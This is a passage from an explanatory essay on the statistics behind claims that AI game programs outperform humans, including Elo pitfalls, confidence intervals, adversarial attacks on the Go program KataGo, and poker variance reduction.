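| Hirano | 5th (women) | 100% |
| Kihara | 13th (women) | 100% |
| Shiomi | 32nd (women) | 75% in February, 100% in March |
| Nagao | 195th (women) | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99th (men) | 33% |
| Okano | 179th (men) | 100% |
| Igarashi | 211th (men) | 50% |
| Ono | 296th (men) | 0% |

(Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, say that Ace beat eight of nine professionals that spring. Sony's table of results has nine columns, but two of them are for Shiomi, which may explain the difference.)

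Ace beat a former women's world number 5 and lost to a man who had never been ranked higher than 296th. Men and women are ranked separately, so these results don't contradict each other, but headlines about them would leave very different impressions. After losing, Hirano guessed that Ace could reach the top ten among women and about 50th place among men. The guess for men looks generous, because Ace had mixed results against men who had never been in the top 90. However, Ace played each of them only a few times, and some of their best rankings are old, such as Ryuzaki's, which dates from 2017.

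These results are remarkable, and they make the 2024 robot a poor guide to what robots can do now. But five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. Also, all eight professionals were playing Ace for the first time and had never practised against anything like it, while Sony had already trained Ace on shots from its earlier matches, including some against professionals.

Hirano said that against a person it is easy to spot weaknesses and possible to guess how an opponent who is losing will react, but that neither approach worked against Ace. Perhaps professionals would find other methods after a few weeks of practice. Shiomi played Ace again 20 days after their first session and did slightly worse. This is weak evidence either way, because it is the only rematch in the table and Sony was still working on the robot during this period.

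### When people can come back and try again

In 2019 OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, its system for the five-on-five video game Dota 2. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents, these players knew they were facing a machine. Vinyals and colleagues report that OpenAI Five defeated a team of professionals and 99.4% of online players, although it played a simplified version of the game with a restricted choice of characters.

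A system with a win rate like 99.4% may still have a weakness that opponents can learn to exploit. Suppose it plays 1,000 games and loses six. Six different teams might have won once each, through skill or luck. Or one team might have found a weakness and won six times in a row. The win rate is the same in both cases, but in the second it could collapse as soon as the winning team told everyone else what to do.

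A percentage of games also differs from a percentage of players, because a team that plays fifty games counts fifty times in the first and once in the second. If most people lose once and leave while a few keep playing until they win, the share of people who have ever beaten the system will exceed the share of games it has lost. A public event should report both percentages, along with the record of each team that won more than once.

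### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Go provides the clearest case of a very strong system with a weakness that people can learn to exploit. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, trying to surround territory. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. Programs have been better than the best people for years, and KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest that anyone could download when researchers began looking for ways to beat it.

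Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, rather than to be a better Go player overall. The program learned by playing against a copy of KataGo that never changed, instead of against itself as KataGo had. While choosing its moves, it could query the copy to predict what KataGo would do next. Since a new program would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, the researchers started it against early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

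Their first successful attacker relied on a scoring technicality. It got KataGo to pass when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer games, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. After the researchers added a simple rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained another attacker against the repaired KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring around some of the attacker's own stones, and gradually surrounds the ring from outside. A person would see the danger and rescue the group in time. KataGo typically continues to estimate its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring, when the game is already lost.

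KataGo usually looks ahead before it moves, and looking further ahead helps, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any person when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

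The attacker beats KataGo but plays Go very badly in general. Wang and colleagues found that it loses to human amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo.

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put its rating about 620 points above KataGo's. The amateurs beat the attacker, so their ratings would have to be higher still, and the formula would predict that they beat KataGo even more often than the attacker did, when in fact amateurs lose to KataGo. Ratings work well when all the players try to play good Go, as most do, but they give wrong predictions when someone plays in a way that is only good against one particular opponent.

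People can learn to use the attack themselves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played online without any help from a computer, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone, human or machine. Other players have since used the same kind of attack against several other leading Go programs.

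Nobody seems to have found this weakness earlier, although professionals and enthusiasts had trained with KataGo since 2019 and many of them must have lost to it hundreds of times. Letting people play a system for a long time is therefore a useful but inconclusive test. An attacking program trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo found the method, and a person could then copy it from the game records.

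### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the ring attack to its training. This worked against the original attacker, which eventually lost all 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, the attacker used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

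*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions and on other weak spots as people found them. A newly trained attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version with a new trick that doesn't involve rings, although it worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

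The researchers tried to defend KataGo by training it against an attacker, training the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeating this nine times. The final version could beat all the attackers it had trained against. However, a new attacker that had never played the earlier versions, and had less than 5% as much training as KataGo, won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Its win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 positions per move, so the defence did make KataGo considerably harder to beat. The last attacker from the repeated training still won 42% of its games at 65,536 positions per move, but training it had taken about a quarter as much computing power as training KataGo.

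The weakness might have come from the type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its network evaluates whether a group of stones is safe by combining information from nearby points, which might fail when the group is a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that lacks this bias towards nearby points. It reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals, but an attacker still beat it 78% of the time, again with rings. The researchers now suspect the training method. A program that only plays against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never learn that they exist.

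The defences partly worked. Defending against one fixed attack is easy, and each defence meant that new attacks took more effort. But an attacker who could keep training always found another way to win. People need far less effort to avoid the trap. Tseng and colleagues note that an experienced player can easily explain the defence to a novice.

### Average-case and worst-case strength

Average-case strength is how well a system does against opponents drawn from some population, such as everyone on a ladder. Worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent who is best at beating it. For a given set of possible opponents,

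average-case strength = the sum of (share of opponents of each kind × chance of beating them)

worst-case strength = the lowest of those chances

Suppose KataGo plays 1,000 people, always beats the 999 who don't know about rings, and has a 10% chance against the one who does. Its average win rate is 99.9%, and its worst is 10%. If another 99 people learn about rings, its average falls to 91%, although the program hasn't changed. Percentile-of-humans claims are almost always about the average case, and they assume that the opponents' knowledge won't change.

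It is easier to prove that a system's worst-case performance is poor than to prove that it is good. Game theorists measure worst-case performance by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible counter-strategy would win against a player than perfect play would allow. Go has far too many positions for anyone to calculate this. A successful attack proves that a system is at least as exploitable as the attack shows, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough.

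There are good reasons to think that a weakness like KataGo's does not make the claim of superhuman strength false. KataGo still beats practically everyone who plays it without knowing the trick, including the best professionals, and people can still learn a great deal about Go from it. The attack was also developed under conditions no human champion faces, since nobody can copy a champion, stop the copy from learning, and play against it indefinitely while reading its thoughts. Perhaps some strange strategy would beat the best human player 97% of the time for a game or two, but the player would then notice and change something. The version of KataGo that the researchers attacked could not learn between games.

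People expect a champion to do more than beat strangers. Rivals study a champion's old games, prepare surprises and share what they find, so a player who falls for the same trick every time doesn't remain champion for long. A human who ranks above 99.8% of players has usually faced some of this pressure. AlphaStar earned its ranking in 90 games under changing names, which made it harder for opponents to study its play. After the attacks on KataGo, a person could win without a computer's help against programs they had no special access to, which somewhat weakens the objection that the attackers had unfair access.

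Besides AlphaStar's three main agents, DeepMind trained "exploiters" to find weaknesses in other agents, so that the main agents could learn to deal with them. Among all the agents, the researchers counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Only about 200 involved main agents alone, which suggests that the main agents had become harder to exploit, at least by other programs. The count doesn't show what a determined professional could have done with a month of practice, and Churchill thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

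KataGo seems best described as superhuman at Go as people normally play it, but with a weakness that a competent amateur would not have. How much this weakness matters depends on what the system is used for. A student using KataGo to review a game can mostly ignore it, but a tournament organiser offering a prize to anyone who beats KataGo could not, because every contestant would have a reason to learn how to exploit it.

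## What does a rating say about an AI's place among humans?

AlphaStar played 90 games, but DeepMind could rank it among about 90,000 people because all the players had ratings. Most claims that an AI beats a certain percentage of human players at a game rely on ratings in this way.

The rating estimated from a set of games is the one at which the expected score equals the actual score. Suppose a program plays ten games against people rated 1600 and ten against people rated 2000, and scores 11 points out of 20. For those games, the Elo formula gives an expected score of 7.9 for a player rated 1700, 12.1 for one rated 1900, and 11 for one rated 1848, so the program's estimated rating is 1848.

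Game sites usually update ratings after every game instead:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K is a constant that the site chooses. With K = 10, someone who beats an equally rated opponent gains 5 points and the opponent loses 5. An unexpected result moves both ratings further.

### Ninety-nine wins against weak players

If all the opponents have a rating of 1500 and there are no draws, the estimate is simply

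rating = 1500 + 400 × log10(wins / losses)

| Wins in 100 games | Implied rating | Effect of one more win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1500 | +7 |
| 75 | 1691 | +9 |
| 90 | 1882 | +20 |
| 98 | 2176 | +122 |
| 99 | 2298 | no finite rating |
| 100 | no finite rating | |

Winning 99 of a hundred games instead of 98 raises the estimate by more than 120 points, yet luck alone can easily change the number of wins by one. A program that has a 99% chance of winning each game will lose none of its hundred games 37% of the time, one game 37% of the time and two games 18% of the time. If it loses none, the formula divides by zero. Any sufficiently high rating fits a perfect score, so a perfect score sets a rough lower limit on the program's rating but no upper limit.

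Rare losses may also have nothing to do with skill. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's general. The agent won 22 of 23 games against an earlier program, zero v3, and lost the other because of a connection failure. Its estimated lead of 537 rating points over zero v3 depends on counting that loss, because the agent won every other game and a perfect record gives no finite estimate.

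Updating after every game doesn't solve this problem. With K = 10, a program rated 2300 gains 0.1 points for beating someone rated 1500 and drops 9.9 for losing, so one loss cancels about a hundred wins. Choosing opponents close to the program's own strength is much better, since each game then gives more information about how strong it is.

### Why a rating doesn't travel

The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so if a site gave everyone another 500 points, its predictions would stay the same. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) point out in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that if two groups of players never meet, directly or through a chain of other opponents, their ratings are not comparable. Two chess clubs that start every newcomer at 1500 will both average about 1500, even if one club is full of schoolchildren and the other is full of professionals.

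The scale can also drift within a single pool. In the plain Elo system, the winner of a game takes points from the loser, so the total changes only when people join or leave. Someone who joins with 1500 points, loses 200 of them and quits leaves those 200 points with the other players, whose average rises although nobody has improved. Someone who joins at 1500, becomes an expert and leaves at 1900 lowers the others' average. A developer who converts a rating into a percentile should therefore use the distribution of ratings on the same site at about the same time.

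Even a single site may have several scales. Lichess rates each player separately in each format, such as bullet, blitz and rapid, which allow increasing amounts of time. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) reports that one program reached 1991 in bullet, 1829 in blitz and 1884 in rapid, after 100 to 200 games in each. The program searched less when it had less time, so it probably didn't play its best chess in bullet, where its rating was highest. But its opponents had less time too, and the rating measures only how it did against them.

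Developers often estimate a chess program's strength by playing it against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, at a reduced skill level. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) lists ratings of about 1,320 for level 0 and 2,204 for level 5, but notes that they depend on the hardware, the version and the time control. These ratings come from games that Stockfish played against itself. At level 0, Stockfish still searches far ahead but is programmed to often pick a worse move, so it doesn't lose the way a human beginner does. A program that won 99 of 100 games against level 0 would get a rating of about 2,118, but that rating would not be a reliable guide to its percentile among human players.

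### One chess program, two ratings

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play chess without searching through future moves. They took positions from 10 million human games, used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained the network to predict those estimates. The network plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

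On Lichess, this program earned a blitz rating of 2895 over 174 games against humans, and 2299 over 228 games against opponents that were nearly all bots (accounts that programs play from). Although the same program earned both ratings, a player rated 2895 would be expected to score 97% against one rated 2299 if the two numbers were on the same scale.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

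- People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, and bots don't. This matters because the program sometimes fails to finish a won game. When several moves all look certain to win, it may switch between plans without completing any of them. The researchers added a partial fix that uses Stockfish.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play against bots, so humans and bots form two separate pools whose ratings may not match.
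- The program makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do. This explanation relies on a chess master's informal analysis of its games.

The researchers did not test which explanation is right, but their other results give some support to the second. In their own tournament, where the programs played each other, Stockfish finished 636 points ahead of the new program. On Lichess, Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, earned a rating of 2940 against bots, just 45 points above what the new program earned against humans. A bot rated 2299 therefore seems to be much stronger than a human with the same rating, although Stockfish's Lichess rating comes from only 42 games.

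The 2895 rating is the relevant one for a claim about humans. Ruoss and colleagues use it to describe the program's play as grandmaster level, and say that this holds only against human opponents. The weaker claim that the program beats most people doesn't depend on which rating is right. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that only 10% of Lichess players had ratings above 2000, so even a rating of 2299 would put the program ahead of more than 90% of them.

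A rating error matters more for a program in the middle of the distribution. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that another chess program has a blitz rating of 1493, better than 51% of Lichess players. Only about seven of its 55 blitz games (13%) were against humans. If bots' ratings are as poorly aligned with humans' as the DeepMind results suggest, the true percentage could be very different. Bot pools can also be small. The programs in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) had few weak bots to play, so the weakest versions met the same opponents repeatedly and often repeated games, which added little information.

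Readers can easily overlook these differences when numbers from several scales appear together. For example, one sentence in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating as 3652 on a list of chess engines and the DeepMind program's as 2895 on Lichess. The paper labels both scales correctly, but the 757-point difference between the ratings has no meaning.

### Suphx and the top 0.01%

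In 2020, Microsoft researchers claimed that their mahjong program ranked above 99.99% of officially ranked players on Tenhou, a Japanese site with more than 350,000 active users. The program learned from the games of strong players and then improved by playing against itself (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, *Suphx*, 2020). In Japanese mahjong, four players compete to complete a winning hand of tiles and are placed first to fourth at the end of each game.

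Tenhou ranks players on a ladder of levels instead of using Elo. Players gain points for finishing first or second and lose points for finishing last, and these points move them up or down the ladder. The levels end at 10 dan, though a few players have earned an honorary title beyond that. The penalty for finishing last grows with each dan level, from 120 points at 6 dan to 180 at 10 dan, so staying near the top is hard.

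The 99.99% figure comes from each player's record rank, the highest level they have ever reached, which for Suphx was 10 dan. If the reference population is the site's 350,000 active users, about 35 people had done as well or better. But a record rank never goes down, so it favours anyone who plays a lot and eventually has a lucky run. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that more than 100 players have reached 10 dan at some time and that "their true levels can be very different".

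They therefore also report the stable rank, which Tenhou uses to measure long-term performance:

stable rank = (5 × first places + 2 × second places) / last places − 2

Stable rank estimates the level at which a player's gains and losses would balance. A player who finished in each of the four places equally often would have a stable rank of 5 dan.

| Player | Games | First | Second | Last | Stable rank |
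| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suphx | 5,760 | 29.3% | 27.5% | 18.7% | 8.74 |
| Top humans, combined | 8,031 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 20.5% | 7.46 |

Suphx finished first only slightly more often than the humans did and last slightly less often. Mahjong involves so much luck that it takes thousands of games to measure such small differences. In 100 games, Suphx would finish last about 19 times, but 15 or 23 times would not be unusual. With 29 first places and 27 second places, its stable rank would be 11.3 if it finished last 15 times and 6.7 if it finished last 23 times. Even over 5,760 games, luck would typically move its stable rank by about 0.4 dan. The gap between Suphx and the humans is 1.28 dan, which is probably too large to be luck.

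Li and colleagues conclude that Suphx outperforms "most top human players", but the table doesn't quite show this. Its second row combines the results of players who had reached 10 dan. After reaching that rank, most of them played mainly in Tenhou's "phoenix room", which is closed to AI systems, so none of them had enough games in the room where Suphx played to give a reliable individual result. The researchers therefore treated them as one player. Suphx did better than the group's average, but that doesn't show how many of these players it would beat. The choice of room was at least fair, because the human results come only from games in the same room as Suphx's.

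*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that two other programs, NAGA and LuckyJ, have since reached 10 dan as well, and that LuckyJ has beaten human professionals.

### Third place on a small site

DeepMind tested its program DeepNash on a much smaller site, Gravon, which is the largest for online Stratego. In this game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag without knowing which piece is which. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepNash played 50 ranked matches on Gravon over two weeks in April 2022 and won 42 (84%). It came third in both of the site's rankings, with a rating of 1799 in the 2022 ranking and 1778 in the all-time ranking.

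Third place is impressive, but the percentage of players it beats depends on the size of the site. Among 300 ranked players, third place is above about 99% of the others. Nobody on such a site could claim to beat 99.99% of players, because that requires a pool of at least 10,000 people. Suphx's percentage therefore partly reflects Tenhou's size, and a smaller percentage on a site full of experts could be a greater achievement. Gravon attracts some of the strongest Stratego players, so DeepNash's place there is probably better evidence of its strength than any percentage would be.

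DeepNash's rating still didn't mean that it was as good as the best people. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, say that DeepNash "did not reach the level of top humans". Their own program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and scored 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Counting draws as half, that is 85%, almost the same as DeepNash's win rate on Gravon, but Ataraxos's result is far stronger because it faced a better opponent.

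### When one number isn't enough

Elo ratings are based on the assumptions that a single number can describe each player's skill and that differences between players add up. These assumptions don't always hold in real games. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when the right order is obvious.

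Suppose A wins 55% of games against B and 55% against C, while B wins 95% against C. A is the favourite against both, so A should be first. But if each pair plays 100 games, A wins 110 games and B wins 140. The ratings that best fit these results put B 77 points above A and predict that B will win 61% of games against A, when B actually wins 45%. Similarly, an AI system that almost never loses to weak players could get a higher rating than an expert who usually beats it.

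In a cycle, there is no right order at all. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. The ratings then depend entirely on who plays whom:

| Pairs that play | Ratings |
| --- | --- |
| All three pairs, equally often | A, B and C are equal |
| A against B, B against C | A is 191 above B, who is 191 above C |
| B against C, C against A | B is 191 above C, who is 191 above A |
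| C against A, A against B | C is 191 above A, who is 191 above B |

In the second row, A is 382 points above C, so Elo predicts that A would win 90% of games between them, but A would actually win 25%. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever differences in strength aren't additive, changing how often each pair plays can change the final ratings. They also prove that any fixed pattern of games that links all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which no further change is expected. Ratings can therefore settle and look trustworthy while predicting results badly. KataGo, the program that learned to beat it, and the amateurs who beat that program formed a cycle of this kind.

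Stratego has a milder version of the problem. Good players have to make some choices at random to hide their pieces, which gives weaker opponents more chances to win. Sokota and colleagues call Elo "useful but flawed" for this game, partly because the margin between two players can be smaller than their results against a third player would suggest.

Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million chess games between strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. The chess players fitted into a consistent order where pairs had met often enough to give reliable results. The StarCraft players fitted less well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real games break Elo's assumptions and that players' strength changes over time, but that Elo still predicts results well.

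Predictions about players with very different ratings deserve more caution. Very strong and very weak players seldom meet on Lichess, so the gap between their ratings is mostly the sum of many smaller gaps. Errors in that sum are unlikely to invalidate a claim that a strong program beats most people, but they could easily invalidate a prediction that it would win 99.9% of its games against beginners rather than 99%.

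### More evidence than a single match

Despite these problems, a rating can reflect far more evidence than a match against one champion provides. Straka and colleagues put their Generals.io agent on the game's public ladder for two months, where it played 1,147 rated games and won 82.5% of them. It came first in all ten weekly standings.

The site subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each player's displayed rating, and this margin shrinks as the player completes more games. This helps an agent that plays constantly. To check whether the agent's lead depended on this, the researchers collected all 173,776 ranked games that 14,616 players had played in the period and calculated new ratings. The agent did not play in most of those games, but they show how strong its opponents were.

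It came first under all six methods that the researchers tried, including Elo with three values of K:

| K | Agent's lead | Chance that another player is at least as good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 154 points | 0.3% |
| 20 | 137 points | 6% |
| 40 | 156 points | 25% |

The choice of K barely changes the lead, but it does change how confident we can be in it. A rating reflects roughly the last 400/K games, so K = 10 uses about forty games and K = 40 only about ten. With a large K, the rating responds quickly when a player improves but loses much of the benefit of having so many games. The agent never changed during the two months, so a small K makes more sense.

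Straka and colleagues also break down the agent's games against humans by the opponent's rating on the site's own scale, on which no human went above 107.9 in the weekly standings:

| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |
| 80 to 89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| 90 to 99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |

The agent won less often as its opponents got better, as it should if the ratings measure skill, but it won most of its games against every group. A one-off match would have tested it against only one of these groups. The agent also beat the two highest-rated humans, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, so the claim that it was the best player on the site doesn't depend on Elo's assumptions about players who never met.

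## How many games, and how many people, are enough?

The Generals.io agent won 189 of its 256 games against the site's highest-rated human. Few tests against a champion include that many games. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Neither score is enough on its own to show that the program would have won more than half of a long series against the same opponent.

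### What a 4–1 win is compatible with

Suppose AlphaGo had a fixed chance p of winning each game against Lee. A 95% confidence interval is the range of values of p compatible with the score. The exact binomial method finds the two ends of the range separately.

The lower end is the value of p at which the program would do at least as well as 4–1 only 2.5% of the time. It can do so by winning exactly four games, which can happen in five different orders, or by winning all five:

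5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

The lower end is p = 0.284. The upper end is the win rate at which the program would score 4–1 or worse only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − p⁵ = 0.025 and p = 0.995. AlphaGo's score is therefore compatible with a true win rate from 28% to 99.5%. When a program wins all n games, the lower end is the solution of pⁿ = 0.025.

| Score | Example | 95% interval for the true win rate |
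| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–0 | OpenAI Five against OG | 16% to 100% |
| 4–1 | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 28% to 99.5% |
| 5–0 | Each of AlphaStar's two matches in 2018 | 48% to 100% |
| 10–0 | Those two matches together | 69% to 100% |
| 189–67 | The Generals.io agent against the top human | 68% to 79% |

The Elo formula converts these win rates to rating differences. A 10–0 score puts the program at least 140 points ahead of its opponent. For 4–1, the best estimate is a lead of 241 points, but the interval runs from 161 points behind to about 920 points ahead.

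A 5–0 score is borderline evidence that a program is better than its opponent. An equal opponent would lose all five games one time in 32, or 3.1% of the time. At the 5% threshold, the result passes a one-sided test, which considers only whether the program is better, but fails a two-sided test, which allows 2.5% for an error in each direction. Six wins in a row would pass both.

Many textbooks give a shortcut for the interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed win rate and n is the number of games. This shortcut doesn't work here. For a 5–0 score it gives 100% ± 0%, which would mean that five games had proved the program can never lose.

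The number of games a test needs depends mostly on the size of the difference in skill. A program with a true win rate of 75% needs about 30 games for an 80% chance of a result that rules out equal skill, while one with a true win rate of 55% needs about 780.

The same arithmetic applies when a machine loses. Google DeepMind's table tennis robot lost to all eleven advanced players it faced, which is compatible with a true win rate of up to 28% against such players. Sony's Ace won three of its five matches against elite players in 2025, which gives an interval of 15% to 95% for its true win rate. Those five matches were too few to show whether Ace was better or worse than an elite player.

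### Games that depend on one another

All of these intervals assume that the games are independent and that the chance of winning stays the same from one game to the next. In a real match that chance often changes, because people get tired or discouraged, and they also learn, as the table tennis robot's opponents did after their first game. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems as they gained experience. If the opponent's chances improve with practice, results from the first two games overstate how well the program would do over fifty.

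Dependence also makes a large number of games less informative than it looks. Suppose that a program plays ten games against each of ten people. If everyone is equally likely to beat it, these are 100 independent games. But if some of the ten know how to exploit a weakness and the others don't, each person's results will resemble one another. Statisticians measure the resemblance by a correlation, and the effective number of games is

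total games / (1 + (games per person − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 games carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. In the extreme case, a program always plays the same moves and its opponent repeats a winning line, so the second game adds no information.

### Counting people instead of games

If a model beats 34 of 36 experts, it has beaten 94% of them, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 81% to 99%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that loses to anywhere from about one expert in a hundred to nearly one in five.

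This interval matters only if the claim extends beyond the 36 experts tested. If it doesn't, they are the whole reference population, so choosing them introduces no sampling error. Meta's claim about Cicero was also limited to the players it counted, and Cicero finished above 42 of those 45, or 93%. Extending that figure to similar players would give an interval of 82% to 99%, but the interval would be valid only if the 45 were a random sample, which they were not.

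Showing that a model ranks in a high percentile requires testing it against many people. A model that beats all 36 experts it faces has shown only that it beats at least 90% of experts. To show that it beats at least 99%, it would have to play about 370 without losing to any, and for 99.8% it would need about 1,840. Developers don't run tests on that scale, so claims about such high percentiles need ratings or existing human scores.

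Asking each person more questions makes each individual comparison more reliable, since an expert who loses to the model by one question out of twenty might easily have won on a different twenty. But it doesn't make up for testing too few people. If a model beats all five experts in a study, the result supports only the claim that it beats at least 48% of experts, even if each of the five answered a thousand questions.

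### How Pluribus separated skill from luck

In poker, an excellent player can lose a lot of money on a hand they played perfectly. Brown and Sandholm had to deal with this when they tested Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of the game. Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, played five at a time against one copy of Pluribus. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. The researchers divided $50,000 among them according to their results to give them a reason to try.

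Everyone began each hand with the same number of chips, so the researchers could treat the hands as separate samples. Players also kept the same alias throughout, which let the professionals study how Pluribus played and look for weaknesses.

Ten thousand hands would have been too few without a way to remove luck from the results, so the researchers used a method that *AIVAT* (2016) introduced.

The first part of AIVAT corrects for chance events. Suppose that Pluribus and one opponent have each bet $100, one card is still to come, and Pluribus will win with 80% of the possible cards. On average it gains 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100, or $60. If a good card comes, Pluribus wins $100, which is $40 above that average, so AIVAT subtracts $40. If a bad card comes, Pluribus loses $100, which is $160 below the average, so AIVAT adds $160. The corrected result is $60 whichever card comes.

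In a real hand, nobody knows exactly what each position is worth, so AIVAT uses estimates. Bad estimates don't favor either side. Say the program wrongly values the good card at $80 and the bad card at −$80. Its average estimate is then $48, so AIVAT subtracts $32 after a good card and adds $128 after a bad one. The corrected results are $68 and $28. They still average $60, because the corrections always average zero. Some luck remains, but much less. AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the program's own random choices, since the researchers know the probability of each one.

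The second part of the method uses the fact that the opponents can't see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way if it had held different ones. AIVAT can therefore average the result over all the cards with which the program might have played the hand as it did.

*AIVAT* reports that the method cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a test needs about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a similar reduction, 68%, in a million games that a simple poker program played against itself.

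After these corrections, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or $4.80, since the big blind (a compulsory bet) was $100. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate against such opponents. The standard error, the typical size of the error still due to luck, was 25 thousandths. If AIVAT reduced the standard error threefold, then without AIVAT it would have been about 75 thousandths, larger than the win rate itself, and the professionals would have had to play for more than three months to get the same precision.

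The researchers report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test, meaning that a program that only broke even would do at least this well 2.8% of the time. The two-sided 95% interval is 48 ± 49, or from −1 to 97, so it just includes zero. A one-sided test is reasonable when the only question is whether a program makes money, but this result is significant at the 5% level only if the test is one-sided.

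A second experiment makes the case much stronger. Two other professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program beat them by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Combining the two experiments with standard methods gives a p-value of around 0.003, so luck alone is very unlikely to explain the results.

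But the experiments don't show what percentage of the professionals Pluribus would beat. AIVAT requires knowing a player's strategy, and nobody knows a human's, so the researchers could not measure the individual win rates of the thirteen. Some of them may have won more than Pluribus did. Of the two who played separately, Elias lost by 40 thousandths with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson by 25 with a standard error of 20. Ferguson's loss could easily have been bad luck. Pluribus was better than a group of elite professionals on average, but the researchers would have needed far more hands with each one to claim that it was better than most of them individually.

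### Ten bots against ten professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly gives the same questions about future events to AI systems ("bots") and to professional forecasters whom it chooses for their past results. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

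100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are those that the teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 75%, the score is −22.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a tiny gap. On yes-or-no questions it is the difference between giving the right answer 50% and giving it 50.13%. In earlier seasons the gap was much larger:

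| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The two-sided p-value for summer 2026 is 0.935, which means that if the teams were exactly equal, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal.

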